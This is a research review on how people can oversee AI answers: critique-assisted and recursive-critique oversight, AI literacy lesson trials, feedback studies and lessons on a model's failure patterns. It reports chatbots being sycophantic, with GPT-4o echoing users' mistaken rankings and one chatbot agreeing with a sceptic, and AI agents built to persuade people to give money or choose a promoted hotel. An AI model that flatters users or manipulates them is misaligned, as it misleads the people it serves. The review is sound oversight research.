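People can ask a model to list what might be wrong with its answer, instead of asking whether the answer is right. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues showed people summaries with critiques written by a model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report in *FindTheFlaws* (2025) that the critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws than they found unaided.

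This is some of the best evidence that a model can help people supervise a model. The critiques don't all have to be right, because the reader can check each one against the text. If a critique is that a summary leaves out the date of a trial, the reader can look for the date in the summary and the original.

Recchia and colleagues caution that the tasks were simple compared with problems that require expert knowledge. They also point out that most research on such methods records only whether people judge an answer correctly, not whether they found the real fault. A person may correctly reject a faulty contract summary but blame a clause that is actually fine, and that reason won't help her with the next contract.

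Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who could talk with a model at length answered test questions better than either the model alone or people without it.

Some work may be so difficult that people can't judge even a critique of it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposed giving people critiques of the critiques. If one critic objects to line 12 of a long mathematical proof and another replies to the objection, the reader can concentrate on that line instead of checking the whole proof.

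The researchers tested this with 32 graduates on multiple-choice questions. In the first stage, participants answered alone. In the second, they read two earlier answers before giving their own, and in the third they also read two critiques of those answers. Some questions had a fourth stage, which added two critiques of the critiques.

When other participants had written all the material, people did better at each stage. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% when people worked alone to 83% when they had two answers to consult and 91% when they also had critiques. Pooling several people's work would have helped anyway, so Wen and colleagues compared the result with a majority vote among five people answering alone, which takes about the same total effort and was 82% accurate.

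They then replaced the human material with answers and critiques from two sizes of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model, on harder tests of mathematics and English. The table gives the percentage of questions people answered correctly, with the accuracy of the most recent model output they had read in brackets.

| What people read | Mathematics, smaller model | Mathematics, larger model | English, smaller model | English, larger model |
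|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.8 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Two answers | 53.1 (46.1) | 68.8 (63.3) | 59.4 (52.3) | 67.2 (65.6) |
| Critiques as well | 56.3 (47.7) | 70.3 (61.7) | 67.2 (61.7) | 64.1 (65.6) |
| Critiques of critiques as well | 54.7 (50.8) | 65.6 (64.1) | 64.1 (64.8) | 71.9 (68.0) |

In English, the larger model's answers were right 65.6% of the time. Reading them raised people's accuracy from 34.4% to 67.2%, but people could have got nearly the same result by copying the answers. The important measure for supervision is the difference between people's accuracy and the model's own, which ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 8.6. Each test had 64 questions, so the largest gain amounts to five or six questions.

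People did better than the model output they were judging in 10 of the 12 comparisons, which suggests some benefit, but adding critiques of critiques lowered their scores in three of the four columns. Participants spent about 15 to 25 minutes on each question, far longer than most people would spend checking a chatbot's reply.

The researchers left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This removed its consistent errors, which may be the hardest to expose with its own critiques. In a separate test without people, Qwen2.5-14B criticised pairs of its own answers. When one answer was right and the other wrong, it picked the right one 55.5% of the time. When both were wrong, it found the right answer in only 1.1% of cases, and Gemma 2 did so in 13.6%.

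### Succeeding with help and learning to do without it

Suppose a reader finds four flaws in a summary by herself and six in a similar summary with a model's critique. The second summary will be better as a result, but she may not have become better at finding flaws. With the critique, she is shown a sentence and decides whether the criticism of it is fair. Working alone, she would first have to suspect the sentence. She could become very good at judging criticisms without learning to find flaws that nobody has pointed out.

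If she then checks a third summary alone, she might find five flaws because she has learned what to look for. She might find four again, or only three if she has got used to waiting for the critique. Her score with the critique is compatible with any of these outcomes.

Only a test without the critiques could show which is true. Wen and colleagues had the same people work at several stages, but did not test them alone afterwards to see whether they had improved.

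Sources have the same limitation. A participant who opened one of Theta's links could use it to correct that answer, but it didn't help with the next question. One participant in the experiment by Kim and colleagues wrote that without a way to check, "my gut was my best answer".

People did poorly in these experiments, but they may still be able to learn to do better. Kim and colleagues never told participants during the eight questions whether their own answers or Theta's were right, so participants had little chance to learn which answers to doubt.

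## Trials of general lessons about AI's limits

An AI literacy lesson explains how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. Schools and employers can give such a lesson before anyone uses a chatbot, but finding out whether it works is harder. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence for training educators rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews, which reveal little about what people do afterwards. A few trials have recorded how people used a chatbot after the lesson.

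### Reading about ChatGPT's mistakes

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short written lesson. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to two groups. One group read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other read the same introduction, followed by an explanation of how ChatGPT predicts text and of its limitations and risks, tips for using it well, and screenshots of real mistakes. Students spent an average of just over four minutes on the longer version.

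Everyone then received eight mathematics puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and decided whether to use it. Four of the solutions were wrong. In one puzzle, four girls are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old in some order. ChatGPT's solution made one of them 6, then changed her age to 8 without explanation. Students could have noticed this by rereading the question, but 58.3% accepted the answer.

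Across all students, the acceptance rate for wrong answers was 52.1%. The table compares the two groups.

| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The difference in right answers rejected was statistically significant, but the difference in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance. Across both rows, students who read only the introduction made the right decision 62.5% of the time, compared with 57% for students who read the full lesson. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious of the answers without making them better at telling which ones were wrong.

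This would matter more with a chatbot that is usually right. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and students accept and reject answers at the rates in the table. With the lesson, they would catch less than one extra error and reject 16 more right answers.

The trial was too small to show that the text had no effect on overreliance. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. Some of the rejections counted as underreliance may also reflect a student's wish to solve the puzzle herself rather than doubt about the answer, because she had to reject ChatGPT's solution before she could try.

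When students rejected a wrong answer, they chose the right one from the four other options in only 22 of 69 cases, which is little better than guessing. Even a lesson that taught them to spot errors would therefore have left many with a wrong answer, unless they could also solve the puzzle or look up the answer.

Puppart and Aru consider why the text didn't help. Students who read it felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly so about its limitations, which they may already have known. They also took no longer over their decisions than the other group. Telling people to slow down might not have helped either, because students who thought longer about wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, but those who thought longer about right solutions rejected more of them.

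Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, a short warning that a system was less accurate on unfamiliar data also reduced overreliance. That warning told people when to doubt the system, which a general list of limitations doesn't do. Puppart and Aru also note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust the way they trust ChatGPT.

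A chatbot's errors can still mislead people who have taken a longer course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

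The trial had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so we can't tell whether the training reduced the 14-point loss. It does show that a certificate from such a course doesn't guarantee that its holder will catch a chatbot's mistakes.

### Better conversations and final answers

A lesson can teach people to ask better questions and to press the chatbot when a reply is inadequate, instead of warning them about its answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this approach with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. In a two-hour workshop, the pupils learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong, and discussed common problems in chatbot replies. They then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer,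 tried it on a chatbot, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary.

Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that pupils could use or replace. Unknown to them, half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
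| Accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Score for final answers (out of 20) | 10.29 | 11.38 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted fewer poor prompts and were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question when they accepted one. Their judgements of whether a reply was correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt. Clerc and colleagues interpret this as better judgement, since poor prompts tended to produce poor replies. The small difference for good prompts could be due to chance, so the workshop did not clearly cause the general suspicion that the Estonian text caused.

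However, the workshop pupils were not significantly better at telling good prompts from poor ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act when they noticed a problem. Final answers improved by only about one point out of 20, and pupils had the chatbot's help throughout the test.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes to groups according to the school timetable, so the workshop group may already have been better at science. Another 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The comparison group had no lesson, so an equally long lesson without practice might have done just as well.

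A poor prompt is also easier to notice than a wrong answer. A pupil can compare a prompt with the problem and see that it leaves something out. But the bookkeeper can ask a clear question about a filing deadline and still get the wrong date. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, and the trial did not measure it.

Users can also worsen a chatbot's answers by including their own mistakes in the conversation. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested a lesson about this with 60 adults with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items for an imagined survival situation, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, then submitted a final version. The researchers compared the rankings with those of experts. Participants with worse first rankings tended to receive worse advice.

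Each participant completed two of these tasks before the lesson and two after it. In the lesson, everyone first watched a short video introducing AI literacy and sycophancy. Then 28 participants watched a video on general rules for writing clear prompts, while the other 32 watched one on looking out for a chatbot that merely agreed with them. The second group's video advised them to keep their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

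This advice changed GPT-4o's responses in only one respect. Compared with the general prompting group, GPT-4o was less likely to put a participant's wrong items in exactly the positions she had chosen (odds ratio 0.26), but it repeated those items about as often. For example, if a participant had ranked a useless item second, GPT-4o might recommend it fourth, so its advice would still contain her error.

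Final rankings did not improve either. Both groups had watched the video on sycophancy, so the trial shows only that the extra training made no detectable difference to the result. A lesson on sycophancy might still be better than none. The apparent reduction in copying is also uncertain. On a related measure, GPT-4o had followed the order of the trained group's errors more closely than the other group's from the start, so some of the later fall may be a return to normal.

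### Lower trust and resistance to persuasion

Some lessons aim to change people's general attitude to AI, and a short video can be enough to do this. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) found that people who watched a short video presenting language models as companions attributed more mental capacities to them, such as having intentions, than people who watched other videos or none. A follow-up with 604 people found "nuanced effects" on how much they relied on a model's answers.

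In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) tried to make students more critical of AI by deliberately having them use a weak model throughout a university course in visual analytics. The model, a small version of Qwen that runs on a laptop, was useful but made mistakes often enough to give students a reason to check it. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three ways of working and asked them several times during the course how credible they found the AI. The table gives the 42 students' average ratings at the end, adjusted for their ratings at the start.

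| Way of working | Credibility rating |
|---|---|
| Think first, then consult the model | 5.65 |
| Use the model, then evaluate its output against course materials | 6.22 |
| Use the model without restrictions | 6.60 |

Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant. Students who formed their own answer first could compare it with the model's, which may be why they came to trust the model less.

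Islam and colleagues collected ratings but did not measure how often students checked the model or whether their work improved. They also did not compare the ratings with how often the model was right, so a lower rating might be more accurate or less. No group used a stronger model, so the course can't show whether the weak model helped. Using the weak model was evidently not enough to make students sceptical, because the unrestricted group's ratings had risen by the middle of the course.

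Practising on a weak model could mislead students about stronger ones. One student wrote that if small models could hallucinate so badly, "I can't imagine how much bigger models hallucinate." Larger models usually invent fewer facts. A student who has learned to spot a weak model's obvious errors may also be unprepared for a strong model's rarer, more plausible ones.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a more playful lesson, LLMimic, and tested it with 274 American adults in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. For about 15 minutes, participants play the part of a language model in training. They choose the most likely next word, imitate sample answers, and pick whichever of two replies a scoring system rates higher. In one exercise, the sample data suggests that New York was once considered the capital of the United States, so the "correct" answer to a question about the capital is New York. This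 shows participants how a model can learn a falsehood from bad data. Participants could also ask an AI tutor questions. The comparison group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

Afterwards, each participant talked with an AI agent that tried to persuade them to give to a charity, hand over money for no particular cause, or choose a hotel it was promoting. The money was imaginary. Participants who had taken the LLMimic lesson had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, so if half the people without the lesson were persuaded, about 37% of those with the lesson would be. Given the margin of error, the true reduction in odds could be as small as 4% or as large as 65%.

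It is unclear how the lesson achieved this. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale with LLMimic and from 4.91 to 4.54 with the video. Participants who had used LLMimic rated their own AI literacy higher (55.2 against 51.4 out of 70), but these ratings did not predict who resisted persuasion. Clerc and colleagues likewise found no relationship between pupils' self-reports and their performance.

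Resisting persuasion is also different from catching errors. A participant can refuse to donate to a children's charity without finding anything false in what the agent told her, and someone who refused every request would get a perfect score on this measure. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that LLMimic reduced persuasion for good causes as well as bad ones. People who took the lesson still rated the hotel agent as more truthful, so they were not simply hostile to AI. But the trial didn't test whether they could tell its true statements from false ones.

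### Why practice with feedback might help

The table shows how the lessons differed and what the researchers measured. "Real output" means replies that a model produced while the students were learning.

| Trial | Lesson | Practice on real output | Design and sample | Effect on checking, trust or persuasion | Effect on final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text, about 4 minutes | No | Randomised, 36 students | No clear change in wrong answers accepted; more right answers rejected | Not compared between groups |
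| Clerc and colleagues | Class workshop, 2 hours | Yes | Assigned by class, 116 pupils | Fewer poor prompts accepted; more follow-up questions | 11.38 against 10.29 out of 20 |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Two videos | No | Randomised, 60 adults | GPT-4o copied the exact position of users' errors less, but repeated as many errors | No improvement |
| Islam and colleagues | Instructions for using a weak model in class, one course | Yes | Randomised, 42 students | Lower credibility ratings for students who thought first | Not measured |
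| Fan and colleagues | Role-play with optional AI tutor, about 15 minutes | Only with the tutor | Randomised, 274 adults | Odds of being persuaded 42% lower | Not measured |

The workshop with practice changed what pupils did and slightly improved their answers, while the text and the videos did little for either. Practice may not explain the difference, because no trial in the table gave the same content to two groups and let only one of them practise. The workshop was also about 30 times as long as the Estonian text, its pupils were younger, and the two trials measured different things. It was the only one of the five trials that didn't assign people at random.

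There is still good reason to expect practice to help if learners find out when they were wrong. The bookkeeper can read that ChatGPT sometimes misstates dates without finding out which wrong dates she would have believed. If she judges 20 answers and then sees which were wrong, she can look for what she missed.

The best evidence on feedback comes from experiments that included no lesson. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model before answering again. The model always argued for the right answer with some people and for the wrong answer with others. The researchers told some participants the correct answer after each conversation.

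| | Followed the model that was always right | Followed the model that was always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People who received feedback quickly learned which kind of model they had. People who received none followed an always-wrong model at least as often as an always-right one. Practice alone therefore taught them nothing about the model's reliability, though they had only five conversations. Most participants trusted the model at first, and Jones and colleagues found that feedback worked by lowering trust in bad models, not by raising it in good ones.

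But these participants only had to learn whether to trust a model in general. Someone who knows that a model always gets two-choice questions wrong can choose the other answer. Real chatbots are right about some questions and wrong about others, so users need to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. This experiment doesn't show that feedback teaches people to do that.

People also learn more slowly from feedback when errors are rare. If a model is right 90% of the time, about two users in three will see no error in their first four answers. Accurate feedback will have taught them to trust the model, but not what its mistakes look like. A teacher can solve this by choosing practice examples in which half the answers are wrong, as in the Estonian puzzles. Learners may then think the model is wrong half the time, so the teacher must also tell them its actual error rate.

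The planning game in the classroom research also suggests that information has an effect only when people's choices have consequences. Showing people the better choice made a detectable difference only when they lost time by choosing poorly.

Practice might also work better if it focused on the kinds of task where a particular model fails. But Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) write in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that attempts to teach people these failure patterns have "not fully succeeded".

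### When the model itself is the teacher

No published trial appears to have had one group learn from the model they would later supervise and another group learn from a different teacher, then had both groups judge the model's answers.

Ko, Nanayakkara and Huff (2025), in *We need to avail ourselves of [GenAI] to enhance knowledge distribution*, built a chatbot called Litti on Anthropic's model Claude to teach older people about generative AI. Twelve residents of a senior living centre, aged 76 to 90, used it in sessions of about an hour. As part of the lessons, they looked up health information, wrote birthday cards and tried Litti as a companion. The lessons also covered scams, fairness and other risks. Participants' ratings of their own AI literacy rose by about half a point on average, but the increase was not statistically significant.

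The trial had no comparison group, so the residents might have gained as much from a leaflet. The researchers also didn't test whether the residents could recognise Claude's mistakes. One resident, a retired eye doctor, judged an answer about dry eyes and found that it matched what he would have told a patient, but he could do this because of his medical training rather than anything Litti had taught him.

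Another resident told Litti that she was sceptical of AI, and it replied, "You're right to have that skepticism." This may have been good advice, but a chatbot that tends to agree with people might also have reassured an enthusiast. A third resident worried that the lesson would make people comfortable with AI without making them cautious enough, and the study can't show whether it does. Ko and colleagues propose a trial comparing Litti with a video or website to find out whether a chatbot is better at "teaching about itself". The trial would address the third resident's worry only if it also included wrong answers for people to catch.

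LLMimic had a comparison group, and its tutor may have been the same model that participants later faced. Fan and colleagues' appendix lists GPT-4.1 for both the tutor and the persuading agents, though the main text names ChatGPT-4o for the agents. But using the tutor was optional, and everyone who had access to it also did the role-play, so the role-play alone could explain the lower odds of persuasion. To isolate the tutor's effect, the study needed a group that did the same exercises without it.

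*Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025) describes a school module in which pupils practise with a chatbot and an AI system grades their prompts. The grader was accurate on most criteria but sometimes misinterpreted what a prompt was for. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the module with other ways of teaching AI literacy.

A lesson's content may matter more than who teaches it. Researchers wrote the Estonian text, and it still led students to reject correct answers more often. Students would probably have had the same difficulty if ChatGPT had delivered the text, because they still couldn't have told which solutions to doubt. A chatbot could do better by giving people unlimited practice on its own answers, including wrong ones, but it would need an outside answer key to mark that practice reliably.

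## Experiments that teach one model's failure patterns

An answer key also makes a much more specific lesson possible. Researchers can give a model several hundred questions, see which ones it gets wrong, and tell its users what those questions have in common. Stringham and colleagues divide the method into four stages:

1. Give the model questions with known answers, and separate the ones it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.
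2. Look for kinds of question on which it is often wrong, and describe each kind in words.
3. Turn the descriptions into advice, for example not to use the model for linear equations with one unknown, and let people practise applying it.
4. Test whether people now make better use of the model.

People need such a lesson because a model may not struggle with the questions they find hard. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested models on mathematics and programming and found that what is difficult for a model differs systematically from what people judge to be difficult.

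### From chosen examples to written rules

In an early version of the method, people had to work out the patterns themselves. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag assumed that people judge a new case by remembering similar ones. Their algorithm therefore picked the example that would most improve people's decisions on the whole set of questions, then the next most useful one, and so on.

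Participants answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia. They could answer a question themselves or press a button to let the AI answer it, without first seeing its answer. The lesson had nine examples. After each one, participants saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples, then wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI. They could reread their rules during the test.

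The researchers had first examined a real question-answering model, but found only a few small groups of errors. They replaced it with a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Even with such a simple pattern, only 25 of the 50 people who took the lesson wrote the right rules. Some wrote rules that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about musicians.

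Overall, people who took the lesson scored 58.2 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, and people who had no lesson scored 57.6. The comparison favors the people who had no lesson, because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. People who had written the right rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for those who had not, though they may also have been better at the task to begin with.

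Since half the participants had missed the pattern, the next step was to tell people what it was. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first recorded when people who had received no lesson relied on an AI. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which these habits made people less accurate, and a language model described each group.

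The first description was often inexact, so the algorithm looked for counterexamples. One group contained photos of empty highways at night, but the first description didn't mention that the roads were empty. The algorithm found a photo of a busy city street at night that resembled the description but wasn't in the group. Given this and other counterexamples, the language model changed its description to an uncongested highway at night.

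In the lesson, participants tried an example from each group and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the group's description, the advice for it, and how accurate people and the AI were on it. At the end, they repeated the examples they had got wrong. In one experiment, participants spotted traffic lights in blurred photos, and in the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5's help. About 50 people took part in each version of each experiment.

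| Who decided | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lesson | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after the lesson | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lesson helped on the photos but not on the questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than the participants, so they had little to gain by overruling it. Participants also saw an explanation with each answer, and some explanations included a statement that GPT-3.5 couldn't answer the question, so people had a warning even without the lesson.

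It is also uncertain how much the written rules contributed to the improvement on the photos. Another group practised on examples with feedback but did not read the rules, and scored 80.4%. The difference between 80.4% and 82.6% could be due to chance, so the practice may account for much of the improvement. Everyone, including the people who had no lesson, had also read a card listing the AI's accuracy on several kinds of photo, so the experiment measured what the lesson added to that information.

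### Patterns worth teaching

Stringham and colleagues investigated why the lesson had failed on the multiple-choice questions. One possible reason was that GPT-3.5's errors had no pattern, in which case no lesson could have described them. To check this, they defined two measures for any group of questions:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

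Suppose a model answers 200 of the bookkeeper's questions and gets 40 wrong. Thirty of the questions are about depreciation, and the model gets 15 of those wrong. This group's coverage is 15/40, or 37.5%, and its error ratio is 15/15, or 1. If she stops using the model for depreciation, she avoids 15 errors and gives up 15 correct answers. The model's error rate on the other 170 questions is about 15%, compared with 20% on the whole set.

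If she couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all before, doubting every answer about depreciation would raise her AUC from 0.5 to 0.64. This is slightly better than people did with a chatbot's explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. But she can't tell from the pattern which half of the depreciation answers are wrong.

Good advice needs both high coverage and a high error ratio. A description such as "complex problem solving" might cover most of a model's errors, but it would also cover many correct answers. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model got at least one in three of the group's questions wrong. They add that a lower threshold may suit fields such as medicine, where an error can do more harm.

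A user who follows accurate advice can still get more questions wrong. In a group with an error ratio of r, the model answers 1/(1 + r) of the questions correctly. At the threshold of 0.5, that is two thirds, so someone who answers these questions herself gains only if she does better than that. In the 2023 experiment, people working alone answered only 52.8% of all the questions correctly. Many of them would have needed a reference book to benefit from a warning.

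The patterns did exist. Stringham and colleagues grouped GPT-3.5's answers by the subject labels that came with the questions. In health, two subjects passed the threshold and together covered 36.7% of the errors. In mathematics, all five subjects passed, so the advice would amount to not using GPT-3.5 for mathematics at all.

Grouping errors by subject is convenient but may not be the best method. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's success varied widely between prediction tasks on the same data, and that broad subject expertise did not explain the differences. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) compared 18 models on questions from six tests and found that errors formed clearer groups when he sorted the questions mainly by which models failed on them than by their content. Most of these groups combined questions from different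 tests, such as school science and mathematics. A user who reads one of these questions might be unable to tell that it belongs to a group.

### GPT-4o describes its own errors

The descriptions could also have been at fault. Stringham and colleagues tested this by checking whether automatic methods could rediscover the patterns already known from the labels. In the simplest method, they showed GPT-4o all of a model's errors and asked what the errors had in common. Another model then scored the descriptions from 1 to 5, and its scores were close to a human judge's. A score of 4 means a description has the main idea but may miss minor details, and a 3 means it leaves out something important.

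The simple method scored 4.47 on GPT-3.5's errors in mathematics and 3.50 on its errors in health. The 2023 method scored 2.40 and 2.67, even though the newer GPT-4o wrote its descriptions. The participants in 2023 may therefore have learned from vague or misleading rules.

An inexact description of a model's failure pattern can lead people to check the wrong kind of problem. In one case, the failures were in multiplying and dividing fractions, but a description emphasised adding and subtracting them, so someone who followed it would check the additions and trust the multiplications.

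The researchers also used GPT-4o to describe the errors that five models, including GPT-4o itself, made in school mathematics. When GPT-4o described its own errors, the task was close to writing a lesson about itself, but with a record of its errors to work from. The table shows the scores for the simple method, with and without the failing model's step-by-step working.

| Model that made the errors | Known patterns | Score from the errors alone | Score with the working as well |
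|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 3.67 | 3.13 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 2.86 | 3.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 3.92 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 3.66 | 3.86 |

GPT-4o described its own errors moderately well, and was not clearly better or worse at describing them than at describing other models' errors. There was only one known pattern to find, so we can conclude little more from its score.

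The errors also probably came from an earlier version of GPT-4o than the one that described them. Stringham and colleagues took the errors from *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in July, and the version that wrote the descriptions dates from August.

Mishra and colleagues had calculated the correct answers with mathematical software, so GPT-4o did not have to detect the errors itself. The scoring was also lenient. It compared each known pattern with the best-fitting description and took no marks off for wrong descriptions, even though a user would learn those too.

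Some descriptions of a model's failures may be more useful if they explain how the model goes wrong instead of naming the topic. Mishra and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o did badly on simultaneous equations because it relied too heavily on decimal approximations when working with fractions, which a user can look for in the answer. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) takes a similar approach on a larger scale, classifying in plain language why 83 models failed on 35 sets of questions. It is a tool for developers and researchers, so whether it would help ordinary users is unknown.

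### What people learned from the lesson

Finally, the 2023 experiment may have missed some of what people learned, because it measured only whether their final answers were right. For example, a participant might learn that GPT-3.5 often fails at a kind of mathematics that she can't do either. She would probably get such questions wrong whether she trusted the model or not, so her score wouldn't show that she had learned anything.

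Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 participants only whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions, would not use it, or were uncertain. The participants then took a lesson based on the descriptions from 2023 and judged the same questions again. Eighteen participants did better the second time. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention.

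The average conceals large differences between subjects. The table gives the share of correct judgements for some of them.

| Kind of question | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Questions that match no description | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
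| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Moral scenarios show how a lesson can cause overreliance. No description mentioned them, but one stated that GPT-3.5 tends to do well on questions related to sociology, and participants seem to have thought this included moral scenarios. They expected GPT-3.5 to fail in 16 cases before the lesson and in only 3 afterwards. With statistics and machine learning, participants made the opposite mistake. They probably applied a warning about calculations to these subjects too, and rejected help that would have been good.

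Some of the overall improvement may come from how the researchers scored the answers. They used the lesson's advice as the standard, but participants had not read the lesson when they first answered. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, so the correct response was "uncertain". The share of correct judgements on these five rose from 0 to 0.63, which would raise a participant's overall score by about 0.16. The overall improvement averaged 0.20 for people without a graduate-level background in computer science and 0.11 for the others, so these five questions could account for most of it.

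The study also had no control group, and some participants might have changed their minds on seeing the same questions again, even without a lesson. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because most of the paid online workers in a pilot had misunderstood the task or given nonsensical reasons. Participants decided whether to use GPT-3.5 without seeing its answer, so the study can't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

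### When the model changes

A lesson of this kind describes one version of one model, and even closely related models can have different weaknesses. Mishra and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus answered 89% of school mathematics questions correctly overall and Claude 3 Sonnet 86%. But on word problems on adding and subtracting fractions, Opus was right 70% of the time and Sonnet 34%. Someone who had learned Opus's failure patterns would trust Sonnet too much on these problems.

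Updates can have the same effect even if the user doesn't switch models. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that a new version may do worse on particular tasks even when its average performance improves, and that companies rarely disclose which tasks these are. Users may not notice the decline themselves. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it less accurate.

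Lessons also become harder to write as models improve. In the school mathematics data, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 87% of questions correctly, and five patterns passed the threshold, covering 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly, and only one pattern passed, covering 11.2% of its errors. Stringham and colleagues excluded simultaneous equations from these figures because an accuracy of 0% would have skewed the comparison, though users would particularly want to know about such a failure. In the theory section's invented example, a lesson had to cover a third of all errors to be worth having. A lesson about GPT-3.5 Turbo would just meet that standard, and one about GPT-4o would not.

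Coverage falls partly because of the threshold, since a more accurate model has fewer kinds of question on which it fails a third of the time. Researchers could lower the threshold, but users would then give up more correct answers for each error they avoided. If a model gets one depreciation question in ten wrong, a bookkeeper who stops using it for depreciation loses nine correct answers to avoid one error. She would do better to keep using the model and check those answers.

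Rare errors are also harder to collect. A model that gets 2% of questions wrong will produce only about ten errors in 500 answers, which is too few to reveal much of a pattern. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that actively searches for errors. It alternates between trying new topics and writing variations on questions that a model has already failed, and it uses web searches and code to establish the correct answers. Each question costs less than ten cents. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the program found 11 groups of similar errors, compared with 2 from existing tests.

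Huang and colleagues also compared successive generations of GPT and Mistral models. The newer models' errors formed fewer and tighter groups, often in very specialised subjects such as hyperfine splitting, a topic in atomic physics. A warning about hyperfine splitting is easy to state but wouldn't help someone who uses the model for bookkeeping. For the five models with published figures, between 32% and 51% of the errors that the program found belonged to no group, so a lesson about patterns would leave them out.

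A deliberate search also doesn't show how often users will encounter an error. The program may find 50 ways to make a model fail at atomic physics and only one way to make it fail at payroll tax, but the payroll error could be the one that affects thousands of people.

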